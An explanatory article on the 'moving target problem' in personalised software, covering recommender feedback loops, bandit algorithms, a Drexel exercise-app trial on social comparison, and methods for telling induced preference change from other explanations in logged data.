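# The moving target problem: adaptive systems whose users change in response to them

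## How a system models its user, and how the user moves

The moving target problem arises in designing software that adapts to individual people. Such software builds a description of each user and uses it to change what that user sees. The change can alter what the user does, knows or likes, which makes the description outdated. Streaming services, fitness apps, teaching games and chat assistants can all have this problem.

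Jameson (2007), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, divided what an adaptive system does into two processes. In user model acquisition, the system infers a user model from information about a user, such as her purchases. This model usually covers only a few aspects of her. In user model application, the system uses the model to decide how to behave towards her. Zhu, Dallal and colleagues (2021), in *Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps*, call these processes user modelling and adaptation, and use "personalisation" for the two together. If a person sets up software by hand, for example by choosing her own menu items, Jameson calls the software adaptable rather than adaptive.

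Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how one of China's largest short-video platforms models its users. The platform records how a user responds to each video, such as how long she watches and whether she likes or shares it. From these records it computes an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents her tastes. When she opens the app, the platform narrows a pool of billions of videos to a few million candidates, scores each by how she is likely to respond, and sends the 10 to 20 with the highest scores to her phone. Her responses are added to the records, which changes the embedding and therefore the next batch. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, or 20 to 40 batches. Once the cycle is running, nearly all the evidence about her comes from videos the platform selected.

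### The film example

Ontañón and Zhu (2021), in *The Personalization Paradox*, explain the moving target problem with an imagined Netflix subscriber. She browses a varied catalogue and mostly picks science fiction. The service learns this and fills her screen with science fiction. Once it does, her preference shifts to something else, such as documentaries. The model correctly described her choices in one context (a version of the environment that the system can show), but the adaptation then put her in another.

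This is a thought experiment without viewing data, and Ontañón and Zhu claim only that her preference may change. The reasoning behind it is harder to dismiss. Much work in psychology treats behaviour and preferences as dependent on context, and a system adapts by changing that context. So the more a service relies on a correct model to adapt, the more it changes the conditions in which the model was correct.

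Now suppose the service concludes from a short viewing history that a user likes only science fiction, when she likes many things. It offers her only science fiction, she watches some because there is nothing else, and the new records seem to confirm the error. Ontañón and Zhu call this a self-reinforcing loop. The error can persist even if her tastes never change, because the service gets no evidence about anything it doesn't show her.

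Luo and colleagues' experiment appears to have broken such a loop by accident. In the spring of 2022, the video platform wanted to discourage late-night viewing, and 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling people to go to sleep. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and stopped the boost for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues think the feed had been showing some users so little celebrity content that their few responses were too weak a signal to trigger an update. The boost supplied the missing evidence, and the platform went on serving related videos. On this reading, these users already had a taste for celebrity content. Luo and colleagues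 use the changes in users' feeds to argue against a mere novelty effect, but it would be harder to rule out that the clips themselves created the taste.

The moving target problem and the self-reinforcing loop can also occur together. Suppose the subscriber tires of science fiction but the service offers nothing else. She keeps picking space films because she can't pick a documentary, and her records still look like a fan's. Predictive text may be a case of both. Ontañón and Zhu cite a study by Arnold and colleagues in which word suggestions led people to write shorter and more predictable text. They classify this as a self-reinforcing loop, but the writers' behaviour also changed, moving closer to what the system predicted.

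### How users change

A streaming subscriber might turn to documentaries because months of recommended science fiction have bored her, or because she has started a history degree. The boredom is an induced change, meaning that the system caused it. The degree brings an outside change, which would have happened without the system. Both make the system's old model of her wrong, but only induced change creates the moving target problem. A system can follow outside change by giving more weight to recent behaviour, but induced change depends on what the system does next, so each correction may cause another shift.

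Separating the effect of recommendations from other influences generally requires comparing people who saw different things for reasons unrelated to them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, describes a large comparison of this kind. The researchers randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, they showed each group more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted programmes, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. Other influences on viewing, such as a new degree or a wet summer, should be about equally common in all eight groups, so a difference in viewing between them is probably due to the recommendations.

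Users move in at least five ways. The least dramatic requires no change in the person, because people behave differently when they have different options. In *Player-Centered AI for Automatic Game Personalization*, Zhu and Ontañón (2020) describe *Avian*, an educational game about bird watching from which they hoped to infer each player's style of play. Most players adopted a single style because it was the way to win and most of the content was designed for it. When the designers added more space for explorers and an online gallery for sociable players, a more balanced mix of styles appeared, so behaviour in the first version had reflected the game's design at least as much as the players' own styles.

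Users also change as they learn. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a student who keeps asking a chat assistant for direct answers. An assistant that personalises on those requests will keep giving her answers, when hints might teach her more. Her needs change within a session and over years as her skill grows, but the paper says current methods treat personalisation as a static task.

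Habituation is the weakening of a response to something encountered repeatedly. In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) discuss how an app's prompts to stand up or take a walk can become less effective with repetition, particularly if they come at bad moments or never vary, and may regain some of their effect after a pause.

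A user's tastes can also change, which is different from reacting to the options on offer. The service could tell the two apart by restoring the full catalogue. A subscriber who still chose documentaries would have acquired a new taste, while one who went straight back to science fiction would only have wanted a break from it. The film example does not show which happened, and the service will not find out unless it restores the catalogue.

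Finally, some users act deliberately to influence the system. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with 750 people and a custom-built music player. This let them control the songs and vary only what participants believed about the algorithm. Participants who read that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as participants who read that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported steering the platforms they use themselves. Some ignore things they enjoy to avoid getting too much of the same, and others keep separate accounts for different moods. Their tastes may be stable even though the evidence about those tastes depends on the system, or on what users believe about it.

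Systems for behaviour change, such as exercise apps and tutors, are the hardest case because they are meant to change their users, whereas a film service changes its viewers only as a side effect. If an exercise app works, its user model may describe, in Zhu and colleagues' words, "the user at the start rather than what she has become". An app that had no effect on anyone would not have this problem, so the accuracy of the model is a poor guide to whether the app is any good. An extreme case is TAEMILE, an earth-science learning game that, according to Zhu and Ontañón, classified players as goal seekers or explorers and then nudged each towards the opposite behaviour, because learning the subject takes both. The better the nudging worked, the sooner the classification would be out of date.

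### The name

Jarno Koponen wrote in a 2015 TechCrunch article that personalisation is meant to follow a person's preferences but also shapes them, partly by reducing the choices she can see. Koponen called this "a more general paradox at the very heart of personalization". Zhu and Ontañón took up the idea in their 2020 paper on games. In two 2021 papers that drew on an exercise app, they and their colleagues argued that discussion of the paradox had stayed abstract. They traced it to a conflict between user modelling and adaptation, and distinguished the moving target problem from the self-reinforcing loop. The term "personalization paradox" also refers to an unrelated finding about privacy, that personalisation can make people feel vulnerable and so less willing to adopt a service.

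The philosopher Ian Hacking had earlier used the image for people whom the sciences classify. "They are moving targets because our investigations interact with the targets themselves," he said in *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007), a British Academy lecture given in April 2006. Classifying people changes them, so they no longer quite fit the classification. Hacking called this the looping effect. In one of his milder examples, the carvings at Persepolis show each subject people of the Persian Empire bringing its typical wares to the king, and artisans who improve their wares from year to year also alter the stereotype of their people. Hacking was discussing whole categories, which institutions and experts maintain and which the people in them often know about. A user model describes one person, who may never learn what it contains. Ontañón and Zhu do not cite Hacking, so the shared phrase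 may be a coincidence.

### Multi-armed bandits and exploration

Much of the work on this problem, including the exercise app, relies on multi-armed bandits. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a system must repeatedly pick one of several options, sees a reward only for the one it picked, and has to learn which option gives the best reward. Researchers call the methods for solving it bandit algorithms, or bandits. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines, or "arms", who wants to win as much as possible but does not know how well each machine pays. In a walking app, the arms might be different messages, and the reward the user's steps that day. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) dates the study of such problems to a 1933 paper by Thompson.

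The gambler learns only about the machine she plays, so she has to balance exploitation and exploration. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes exploitation as staying with the option that has paid best so far, and exploration as trying others that might pay more in future. An app that only exploits can get stuck on the worse option. Suppose message A gets a user walking on 60% of days and message B on 50%. The app tries each once, and A fails while B works, which has a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5). A's average is now zero, and B's average can fall but will always stay above zero. After two days, an app that always picks the higher average is therefore in a self-reinforcing loop and will never send A again.

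The simplest remedy is to pick at random on a small share of occasions, whatever the averages say, a rule known as ε-greedy. Thompson sampling is subtler: it picks each option with the probability that this option is the best one, given the results so far. Researchers compare such rules by their regret, which is the expected reward from always playing the best arm minus the expected reward from the rule:

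R(T) = T·μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

T is the number of rounds, μ* is the average reward of the best arm, and μ₁ to μ_T are the average rewards of the arms the rule picked in rounds 1 to T. The app stuck on message B loses 0.1 of a walk every day, so its regret grows in proportion to T. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that with K arms, the best achievable regret grows only as √(KT). At that rate, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret per round.

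These results assume that each arm's odds stay fixed. But a person can tire of a message, and *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) points out that most bandit methods do not allow for this. Li and colleagues warn that if a rule ignores such changes, its regret may again grow in proportion to T. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) defines the two kinds of change in an arm that theorists distinguish. The average reward of a "rested" arm depends on how many times the algorithm has played it, while that of a "restless" arm depends on the time, whatever the algorithm does. These correspond closely, but not exactly, to induced and outside change. A message that regains its force after a pause changes while nobody sends it, which a rested arm cannot do, yet the system caused the recovery by not sending it.

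Exploration is also more likely to alter what it measures when the subject is a person rather than a machine, because each trial shows the user something that can change her. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a boost that placed at most one clip in any user's feed was followed by weeks of extra viewing.

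## The exercise-app study that named the problem

The term "moving target problem" comes from a small trial at Drexel University in Philadelphia, where Zhu and colleagues tested a web app meant to get students walking more. The app relied on social comparison, the habit of judging ourselves against other people. Looking at someone more active (an upward comparison) can persuade a user that she could walk more too, or that she will never catch up. Looking at someone less active (a downward comparison) can warn her, or reassure her that she already does enough. Most fitness apps give everyone the same leaderboard despite these differences. A few research apps, such as *Active2Gether*, asked each user at the start whether she preferred upward or downward comparisons, then showed her people to match. Zhu and colleagues wanted their app to work out the direction from each user's responses.

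### Four profiles a day

Each day, a participant rated her motivation to exercise from 1 to 5 and saw her step count from the day before, which the app fetched from her Fitbit account. She also saw four other "users", each with a meaningless name such as "azb30" and a step count. She could preview any of them but open only one full profile, which gave details such as age, job and hobbies. Then she rated her motivation again. The researchers had invented all the profiles, but comments in the exit survey suggest that participants thought they were real people.

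The contexts in this study were the app's three sets of four profiles. In the Downward set, the profiles had 10, 20, 30 and 40% fewer steps than the participant. In the Upward set, they had 10, 20, 30 and 40% more. The Mixed set had two profiles with 10 and 20% fewer steps and two with 10 and 20% more, so it was the only set that let the participant choose between more active and less active profiles. The app shifted each figure at random by up to 2% to disguise the pattern.

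The researchers enrolled 53 people, with an average age of 22, and asked each to complete 21 sessions within 28 days. On days 1 to 9 (counting only days with a session), everyone saw each set three times in random order. On days 10 to 21, the control group kept seeing random sets, while a bandit chose the set for the experimental group. The bandit's reward combined a participant's steps that day with her reported motivation, so it favoured the set that seemed to work best for her, whether or not she liked it. The analysis excluded five people who completed fewer than 14 sessions, leaving 25 in the control group and 23 in the experimental group.

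Participants had also filled in a 23-item questionnaire at the start, the Iowa-Netherlands Comparison Orientation Measure. Six items concern upward comparison and six downward, and the difference between the two scores served as a person's stated preference. The bandit did not use these answers. Zhu and colleagues kept them to check afterwards whether it had found the right direction for each person.

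### What the bandit picked up

For each day of the trial, Zhu and colleagues correlated the sets that the bandit picked with participants' stated preferences. During the random phase the correlation was close to zero, as it should have been. Once the bandit took over, the correlation turned negative instead of rising towards 1 as the researchers had expected, because the bandit had learned to give people the opposite of what they said they preferred.

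The control group's results suggest that the apparent flip in preferences reflects a weakness in the questionnaire rather than the moving target problem. The app had not adapted to this group, yet on days when its members saw the Mixed set and could choose either direction, their choices had almost no correlation with their questionnaire scores (−0.055). So the questionnaire was a poor guide to what people did in the app even without adaptation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may misremember their habits or give the answer that sounds better. Some of the items also concern topics such as popularity and social skills, which have little to do with step counts.

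Even an accurate questionnaire might have disagreed with the bandit, because someone who enjoys comparing herself with people who are doing worse may walk more when she is shown people who are doing better. With only 23 people, a single day's correlation would also have to reach about 0.41 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. Several days of negative correlations in a row add little evidence, since the bandit tends to repeat its picks.

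Zhu and colleagues still found some evidence that the bandit had detected preferences. On days 10 to 21 it chose the Mixed set in only 13 of 222 sessions, compared with 79 of 268 in the control group. They treat a Mixed pick as a sign of uncertainty, and infer that the bandit had sorted people into upward and downward comparers. The design gives little reason to put weight on this inference because, as they explain, the algorithm handled the three sets as unrelated options and was not given the information that Mixed lay between the other two. A simpler possibility is that Mixed looked like the worst option. In the first nine days, the experimental group averaged 5,717 steps with the Mixed set, 5,987 with Downward and 6,238 with Upward, and Mixed came last in the control group too. Those days were the bandit's starting evidence, and steps made up half of its reward.

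Finally, Zhu and colleagues measured how consistently people chose by calculating an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in choices that comes from stable differences between people. It was 0 in both groups on days 1 to 9. On days 10 to 21 it was 36% in the experimental group and 9% in the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

Zhu and colleagues warn that the rise may partly reflect the narrower menu of profiles, and not only real preferences that the bandit had found. A rough calculation shows how large the menu's effect can be. Suppose half the participants see only the Upward set, the other half see only the Downward set, and everyone picks a profile at random. The first half will pick profiles averaging 25% above their own steps and the second half 25% below, so the measure comes out at 83%, although nobody has any preference. Now suppose the sets vary at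 random, as they did on days 1 to 9, and half the participants always open the most active profile while the other half always open the least active. Despite these consistent preferences, the measure reaches only 40%, because the choices on offer keep changing.

The published figures appear to cover all three sets. If they do, the 0 is evidence against preferences as firm as those. The 36% is much less informative, because a self-reinforcing loop would produce such a rise whether or not the participants had preferences for the bandit to learn.

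### Steps and motivation

The app did not detectably change how much people walked. These are the averages for days 10 to 21:

| Set shown | Control: sessions | Control: steps per day | Experimental: sessions | Experimental: steps per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | 91 | 6,234 | 100 | 5,722 |
| Mixed | 79 | 5,730 | 13 | 5,912 |
| Upward | 98 | 5,643 | 109 | 6,088 |
| All | 268 | 5,869 | 222 | 5,913 |

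Zhu and colleagues point to the trend. The control group had dropped from 6,617 steps on days 1 to 9, while the experimental group had barely moved from 5,978, so the bandit may have prevented a decline. But the control group started higher and the two groups finished within 50 steps of each other, so the control group's drop could equally be a high start evening out. If the bandit had matched sets to the people they suited, we might also expect the experimental group to do better with both Upward and Downward. It did better only with Upward, and none of these differences was significant.

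The trial can't rule out a useful effect either. The averages for individual sets have standard errors of about 550 steps, so the groups would have to differ by roughly 1,500 steps on a set, a quarter of a typical day's walking, before the difference could be distinguished from chance. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small. They add that people could log in at any hour, so some had done much of the day's walking before they saw the profiles.

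On the five-point scale, motivation rose by an average of 0.146 points per session in the experimental group and 0.019 in the control group, and a simple t-test found the difference highly significant (p = 0.0038). In a fuller model that adjusted for gender, race and age, motivation rose by 0.08 in the experimental group and fell by 0.08 in the control group, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.17).

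Zhu and colleagues attribute this to demographic differences between the groups. The fuller model also accounts for each person contributing many sessions, which may matter as much. The t-test appears to have counted every session as separate evidence. A student who tends to feel better after looking at profiles will do so repeatedly, so ten sessions from her provide less evidence than one session from each of ten students. *Selection of and Response to Physical Activity–Based Social Comparisons* (Arigo, Gray and colleagues, 2023) estimates from the first nine days that 18% of the variation in motivation change came from stable differences between people. With about ten sessions per person, the true uncertainty would be about 60% larger than the t-test assumes, which is probably enough to make the result non-significant even before adjusting for demographics.

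*Player Modeling via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Gray, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on the same trial, reports different numbers. Motivation rose by 0.111 in the experimental group and 0.013 in the control group, which was just significant (p = 0.047). Both papers report 53 people enrolled and the same split of 25 and 23, and neither explains the discrepancy. The most likely reason is that the two analyses used different sessions. The degrees of freedom in the 2020 test imply 390 sessions, whereas Zhu and colleagues list step counts for 490 sessions over the same days. They don't say how many sessions their own motivation test used, so this is a guess. The 2020 test also treats sessions as independent, and its p-value is so close to 5% that an error in this assumption could even more easily change whether the result is significant.

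### Whether anyone's preference moved

The researchers gave the preference questionnaire only at the start, so they could not show that the app had turned its users into moving targets. They would have needed to measure preferences again after the adaptation and compare the change with that in the control group. Participants' choices cannot replace the second measurement, because they show which direction a person prefers only when the app offers both, and the 23 people in the experimental group saw the Mixed set only 13 times in total. Ending the trial with several Mixed sessions for everyone would have provided a partial test.

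The trial also found no detectable rise in steps, the change that might have shifted users' preferences. Ontañón and Zhu suspected that as users became more active, they would compare themselves less with people who walked less than they did. Psychologists had not settled this question, and without a detectable rise in steps, the trial could not settle it either. When Ontañón and Zhu report "mixed success" in limiting the moving target problem, they are assessing their design, which left out competition and step goals to avoid pushing people towards upward comparison, rather than an attempt to stop a preference change they had observed.

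The 2021 papers identified the problem but didn't demonstrate it. Zhu and colleagues present it roughly as a reflection on building the app, rather than as one of their three hypotheses. The argument that adaptation changes the conditions in which a model was correct doesn't depend on this trial, which adds almost no evidence for it.

### Preferences from one day to the next

The bandit depended on an assumption common in the psychology of comparison, that each person leans toward either upward or downward comparison and stays that way. Arigo and Gray (2023) tested how well this holds in 112 students, drawn from three samples of 5, 53 and 54 people, using only data from the first seven to nine days, before any bandit took over. The sample of 53 appears to be the one from Zhu and colleagues' trial, since the size, average age, gender split and profile sets all match. It therefore adds information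 about that trial but is not an independent check on it.

Overall, these 53 people chose upward profiles 54% of the time, but their choices depended heavily on which set they saw. The most popular profile was always the most active one available: 10% below the participant's own step count in the Downward set, 20% above it in the Mixed set, and 40% above it in the Upward set. If a system showed such people only the Downward set, their choices would suggest that they liked comparing themselves with people slightly less active than they were. With the Upward set, the same people would seem to want the most demanding comparison they could get, even if their tastes had not changed.

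Participants browsed in fairly consistent ways, but whether a comparison helped their motivation depended mostly on the day. In the 53-person sample, differences between people accounted for 53% of the variation in how long they looked at a profile and 63% of the variation in how many details they opened. For the change in motivation after looking, which was part of what the bandit was trying to raise, the figure was only 18%, and in the 54-person sample it was 4%. Some of the daily variation must be noise, since each change in motivation is the difference between two answers to a single five-point question.

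People were also not especially good at picking comparisons that helped them. In the 53-person sample, average motivation dipped slightly on days when they chose the profile 40% below their own steps or the one 10% above. On days when a person felt more motivated than usual after viewing a profile, she walked more (p = 0.003), although sessions could take place at any hour, so some of the walking may have come before the viewing. In the 54-person sample, which used a leaderboard, the relationship was slightly negative and not significant. Arigo and colleagues also report that in the middle study, the app failed to sync with Fitbit for three days and displayed out-of-date step counts.

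If the best set for a person changes from one day to the next, there may be no lasting best set for a bandit to find. This difficulty is different from the moving target problem. The variation was there before the bandit began to adapt, so much of it may be outside change, caused by a bad night's sleep or a busy timetable. Large daily swings also make induced change harder to find, because they can hide a lasting shift.

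The assumption of a stable trait still has some support. *Adults have rather stable, yet domain-specific tendencies in social and temporal comparisons* retested 421 adults after four weeks and reached the conclusion in its title. This is compatible with the app data, because a person may compare upward on average and still vary a great deal around that average, and how she compares careers may be a poor predictor of how she compares step counts. Arigo, Mogle and colleagues (2020) similarly point out, in *Methods to Assess Social Comparison Processes Within Persons in Daily Life*, that when questionnaires ask people to look back over their lives in general, the answers average over many different situations.

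Repeated measurement can also produce higher estimates than those in the app studies. In *Development of a Mobile Assessment Tool for Understanding Social Comparison Processes*, which compared people with schizophrenia and healthy controls, stable differences between people accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in how they responded to comparisons. A system could then learn something lasting about each user, but its predictions would still be wrong on many days.

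### Later trials

The group next used a phone game, *Step Heroes*, in which teams of three defend a forest and players' real steps strengthen their characters. In *Improving Fairness in Adaptive Social Exergames via Shapley Bandits* (Gray, Villareale and colleagues, 2023), each team had two people and one artificial player. Every day the system set the artificial player's step count, and each person chose one teammate's profile to view in full. The 46 participants played for 21 days, with the artificial player's step count set either at random, by an ordinary bandit or by a new kind of bandit that shared out favourable comparisons according to how much each player contributed.

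The ordinary bandit again did not clearly beat random choice. Its players averaged 171 more steps a day than at the start, while the random group averaged 69 fewer (p = 0.19), and their motivation was slightly higher (p = 0.095). The new bandit did significantly better than random choice on motivation (p = 0.011), but its players walked 313 fewer steps a day than at the start. Each condition had only 14 to 18 people, too few to support firm conclusions.

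The players' own accounts are more useful for understanding preference. When asked how they picked a profile, 44% mentioned choosing the highest step count, 14% a count similar to their own, and 10% a lower one. Players also reported choosing at random (34%) and alternating between teammates (7%). A good part of the sample may have had no directional preference to model. The researchers again gave the comparison questionnaire at the start, as a baseline, and report no second measurement, so this trial could not show a change in preference either.

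More recent work examines why the same comparison helps on one occasion and not on another. Arigo, Bercovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized and adaptive physical activity-based social comparison opportunities*, tested the identification/contrast model in real time with women who had health risks. According to this model, the effect of a comparison depends on whether someone focuses on her similarity to the other person or on their differences. A very active neighbour encourages a woman when she thinks she could become as active, and discourages her when she thinks she couldn't. A user model that records only "prefers upward" doesn't distinguish these reactions, which call for opposite adaptations.

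## Why a system's own records cannot show what changed

The exercise app's records alone could not have shown whether the bandit had found users' real preferences or had only narrowed their choices, even in a much larger trial. Most adaptive systems record what a user saw and what she did, and these records usually fit several explanations for why she did it.

### One log, four explanations

Suppose a film service shows a subscriber ten titles every evening, and she picks one. Each month the service gives more room to the genre she picked most in the month before. After three months, the log looks like this:

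| Month | Science-fiction titles among the ten | Evenings she picked science fiction, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 18 |
| February | 8 | 24 |
| March | 9 | 27 |

She may have no preference. If she picks a title at random every evening, science fiction will make up about 60%, then 80%, then 90% of her picks, because those are its shares of the menu.

She may choose by mood instead. Every menu has something for either mood, so the proportions don't affect her choice. She wanted science fiction on 18 evenings in January and 27 in March because the films she watched made her a fan, which would be an induced change.

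The service may also have had no effect on her taste. Perhaps a science-fiction film was the hit of the winter, her friends kept talking about it, and she would have become a fan of the genre whatever the service had shown her.

Or she likes documentaries as much as ever, but believes that picking one will fill her recommendations with true crime for a month. So she starts science-fiction films more and more often to keep true crime out of her recommendations, and watches documentaries on her sister's account.

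Another three months of the same log would not show which of the four explanations is right, because all four can keep producing the same numbers. Yet they call for different responses. A subscriber with no preference is losing variety without any benefit, a new fan is getting what she now wants, and a subscriber who steers has a viewing record full of films she may not have watched. Real users are probably a mix of these.

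An early simulation shows how misleading a narrowed set of choices can be. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes could not change. At every step, each user picked one new item based on how much she expected to enjoy it and how high it ranked in her list. The simulation used types of recommender common at the time, such as popularity rankings. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps. In the other, they trained at every step after the tenth, on records shaped by their own earlier recommendations.

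Chaney and colleagues then measured how much each user's picks overlapped with those of the user rated most similar to her by the recommender, compared with the overlap under perfect recommendations. After a single round of training, the extra overlap was mild and soon faded. With repeated training it kept growing, with no gain in users' enjoyment. Someone with only the log might conclude that people's tastes were converging. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from the published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender. Their results showed the same pattern, though they were not identical.

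The usual accuracy test offers little protection against a misleading log. Developers hide part of the log and check how well a model predicts it, but Chaney and colleagues point out that this favours models that resemble the one that produced the log.

### Data that separate the explanations

Now suppose that in April the film service shows every subscriber five science-fiction titles and five others, which it picks at random. It also has a comparison group, a random sample of subscribers who have had such even menus since January. And it offers a private mode in which, as subscribers know, their picks have no effect on their feeds. These are the science-fiction picks to expect in April, out of 30:

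| Explanation | Subscriber, usual account | Comparison group | Subscriber, private mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The menu narrowed | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The system changed her taste | 27 | 18 | 27 |
| Her taste changed for outside reasons | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| She is steering | 27 | 27 | 15 |

The figures are based on the assumptions that new tastes last through April and that people in the comparison group don't know the service ignores their picks. If they knew, they would have no reason to use their picks to steer it.

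No single column separates all four explanations. Random menus show when a preference never existed, because people's picks drop as soon as the menu offers fewer of those titles. But a taste that the service created looks the same in April as one that came from the cinema. Only the comparison group can separate these two, provided both groups see the same menus when the service compares them. The exercise-app trial lacked this last step.

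A comparison group also gives only averages. It can show that the service turned subscribers in general into science-fiction fans, but not that it did so to this subscriber, who might have been won over by the cinema. To learn about one person, the service can repeatedly randomise her menus, then compare evenings when she saw the same kind of menu but had seen different ones in the preceding days. If she picks more science fiction after a few days of menus heavy in it, the earlier menus have changed her behaviour. This works for effects that build up and fade within days. A taste that takes months to form would be hard to detect, because over months the random menus average out to much the same mix. To measure slow change, the service has to keep different people on different menus for a long time.

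Users who switch personalisation off look like a ready-made comparison group. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, tested whether such users could replace a randomly assigned control group. Twitter had run four large randomised trials of algorithmic features: personalised emails, personalised push notifications, a filter for low-quality notifications and the algorithmic feed. The control groups never got the feature. The treatment groups got it by default, but between 1 and 10% of their members opted out. Milli and colleagues estimated each feature's effect by comparing the people who kept it with those who opted out, then checked the estimate against the result of the randomised trial.

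In three of the four cases the estimate had the wrong sign, so a feature that raised the outcome seemed to lower it, or the reverse. Statistical adjustment for differences between the two kinds of user did not correct the error. Each trial had millions of users, so a shortage of data can't explain it either. People who look for the off switch evidently differ from those who don't in ways the platform had not recorded.

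The private mode in the table is an example of a measurement taken outside the system. A questionnaire before and after the adaptation is easier to run, but people's answers can be a poor match for their choices, as in the exercise app.

### What past data can identify

A company might hope to avoid experiments by analysing the log it already has. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when this is possible. They consider a person with recorded features X, a prediction Ŷ that a model makes from those features, and an outcome Y that depends on both. A bank's forecast that a borrower will default, for example, can raise her interest rate and so make default more likely. They want to know

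M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks the difference between setting a prediction and merely observing it.

A small example shows the obstacle. Suppose a subscriber who watched x science-fiction films last month sees p = 2x science-fiction titles this month, and watches x films again. Her viewing might depend on her own habits and on the titles she sees:

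y = ax + bp

The recommendations have no effect on how many films a subscriber watches if a = 1 and b = 0, and determine it entirely if a = 0 and b = ½. Because p is always 2x, both versions give y = x and fit every line of the log equally well. Their predictions differ only once the service changes its rule. If it halves the number of titles, so that p = x, a subscriber who used to watch ten films will still watch ten under the first version but only five under the second.

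Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that when a model's prediction is a fixed function of the recorded features, the log cannot identify the effect of the prediction without further assumptions, however long the log is. The log lacks overlap, meaning cases where similar people received different predictions, because a system that always follows its own model never creates them. Such a system's forecasts can also look excellent until its prediction rule changes. If an outcome shifts by α for each unit of the prediction, the average squared error of a model that ignores this effect then rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions.

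The simplest solution is to randomise. If some subscribers with the same history see 20 titles and others see 12, the company can use the log to measure the difference those numbers make. The log still contains no evidence about 40 titles, so the company can evaluate only new models that stay within the range it has tried. Randomising may also be unacceptable. A bank would have to set interest rates at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation prohibits.

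A fixed rule can also be enough if it is more complicated than the behaviour it predicts. Suppose a subscriber's viewing would follow a straight line in x without recommendations, but the service shows p = x² titles. Then y = ax + bx², and any curve in the data must come from the recommendations. This works only if the company knows that habits alone would not have produced a curve, which is a strong assumption.

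The effect of a prediction can also be estimated when predictions fall into a few categories. Suppose the service labels everyone who watched ten or more films a "fan" and gives fans a different screen. People who watched nine films and people who watched ten are nearly alike but see different screens, so a jump in later viewing between the two groups is probably due to the screen. This method and the one that relies on curves both assume that the effects of the person and of the prediction simply add up. Without that assumption, the comparison applies only to people who watched about ten films, and we can infer little from it about someone who watched thirty.

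Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the theory by adding simulated effects of prediction to real census data on income. Giving a model the earlier predictions as an extra input improved its forecasts under a new system when one of the three conditions held, but worsened them when none did. This confirms that the methods work when their assumptions are true, but because the effects were simulated, it can't show how often the assumptions are true in practice. The methods also require the company to have saved its predictions alongside what users did.

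A further difficulty for the moving target problem is that, in the theory, a prediction can change the outcome but not the person's features. That may be reasonable for one month, but over several months, each month's viewing becomes part of the next month's history, so the features are partly the result of earlier recommendations.

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, do include time. In their model, what a person watches this week depends on what she watched last week, on what the platform recommended then, and on chance events:

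xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

The platform sets its recommendations uₜ from a user's latest viewing and its own previous recommendations. Past data can identify the effect g even if the platform never randomises, provided that outside events disturb viewing in two separate weeks and the platform responds.

One of their examples of a disturbance is a rise in the price of Bitcoin, which leads people to watch videos about cryptocurrency. Suppose two people watched the same amount of these videos last week, but only one had watched many the week before. A platform that averages viewing over several weeks to choose its recommendations will now offer that person more of them. Since the two watched the same amount last week, a difference in their viewing this week suggests that the recommendations caused it.

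The argument depends on the earlier week having no direct influence on the viewer. Habituation breaks this assumption, for example if someone tires of cryptocurrency after a fortnight. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding measures of long-term habits to the description of each week. That helps, but a more detailed description makes it harder to find two people who match.

### Users who steer

The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues was designed around the contrast between naive listeners, who do whatever they enjoy most at the moment, and strategic listeners, who do what they expect to bring the most enjoyment over the whole period. Only strategic listeners should behave differently when their beliefs about the algorithm change, or when they learn that their behaviour will affect later recommendations.

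The experiment varied what participants were told about the study's purpose and about the algorithm. Of the 657 people left after exclusions, half had read that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and half that the study was about the music the general public likes. After a five-minute warm-up, some read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read nothing new. They then listened for another five minutes. Everyone's songs were chosen at random from the same pool.

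Participants who had read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time (a ratio of about 1.8, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9). The third group fell in between. Since the text about listening time did not mention likes, the lower figure suggests that people normally press these buttons partly to inform an algorithm, and press them less when they think it doesn't use their ratings.

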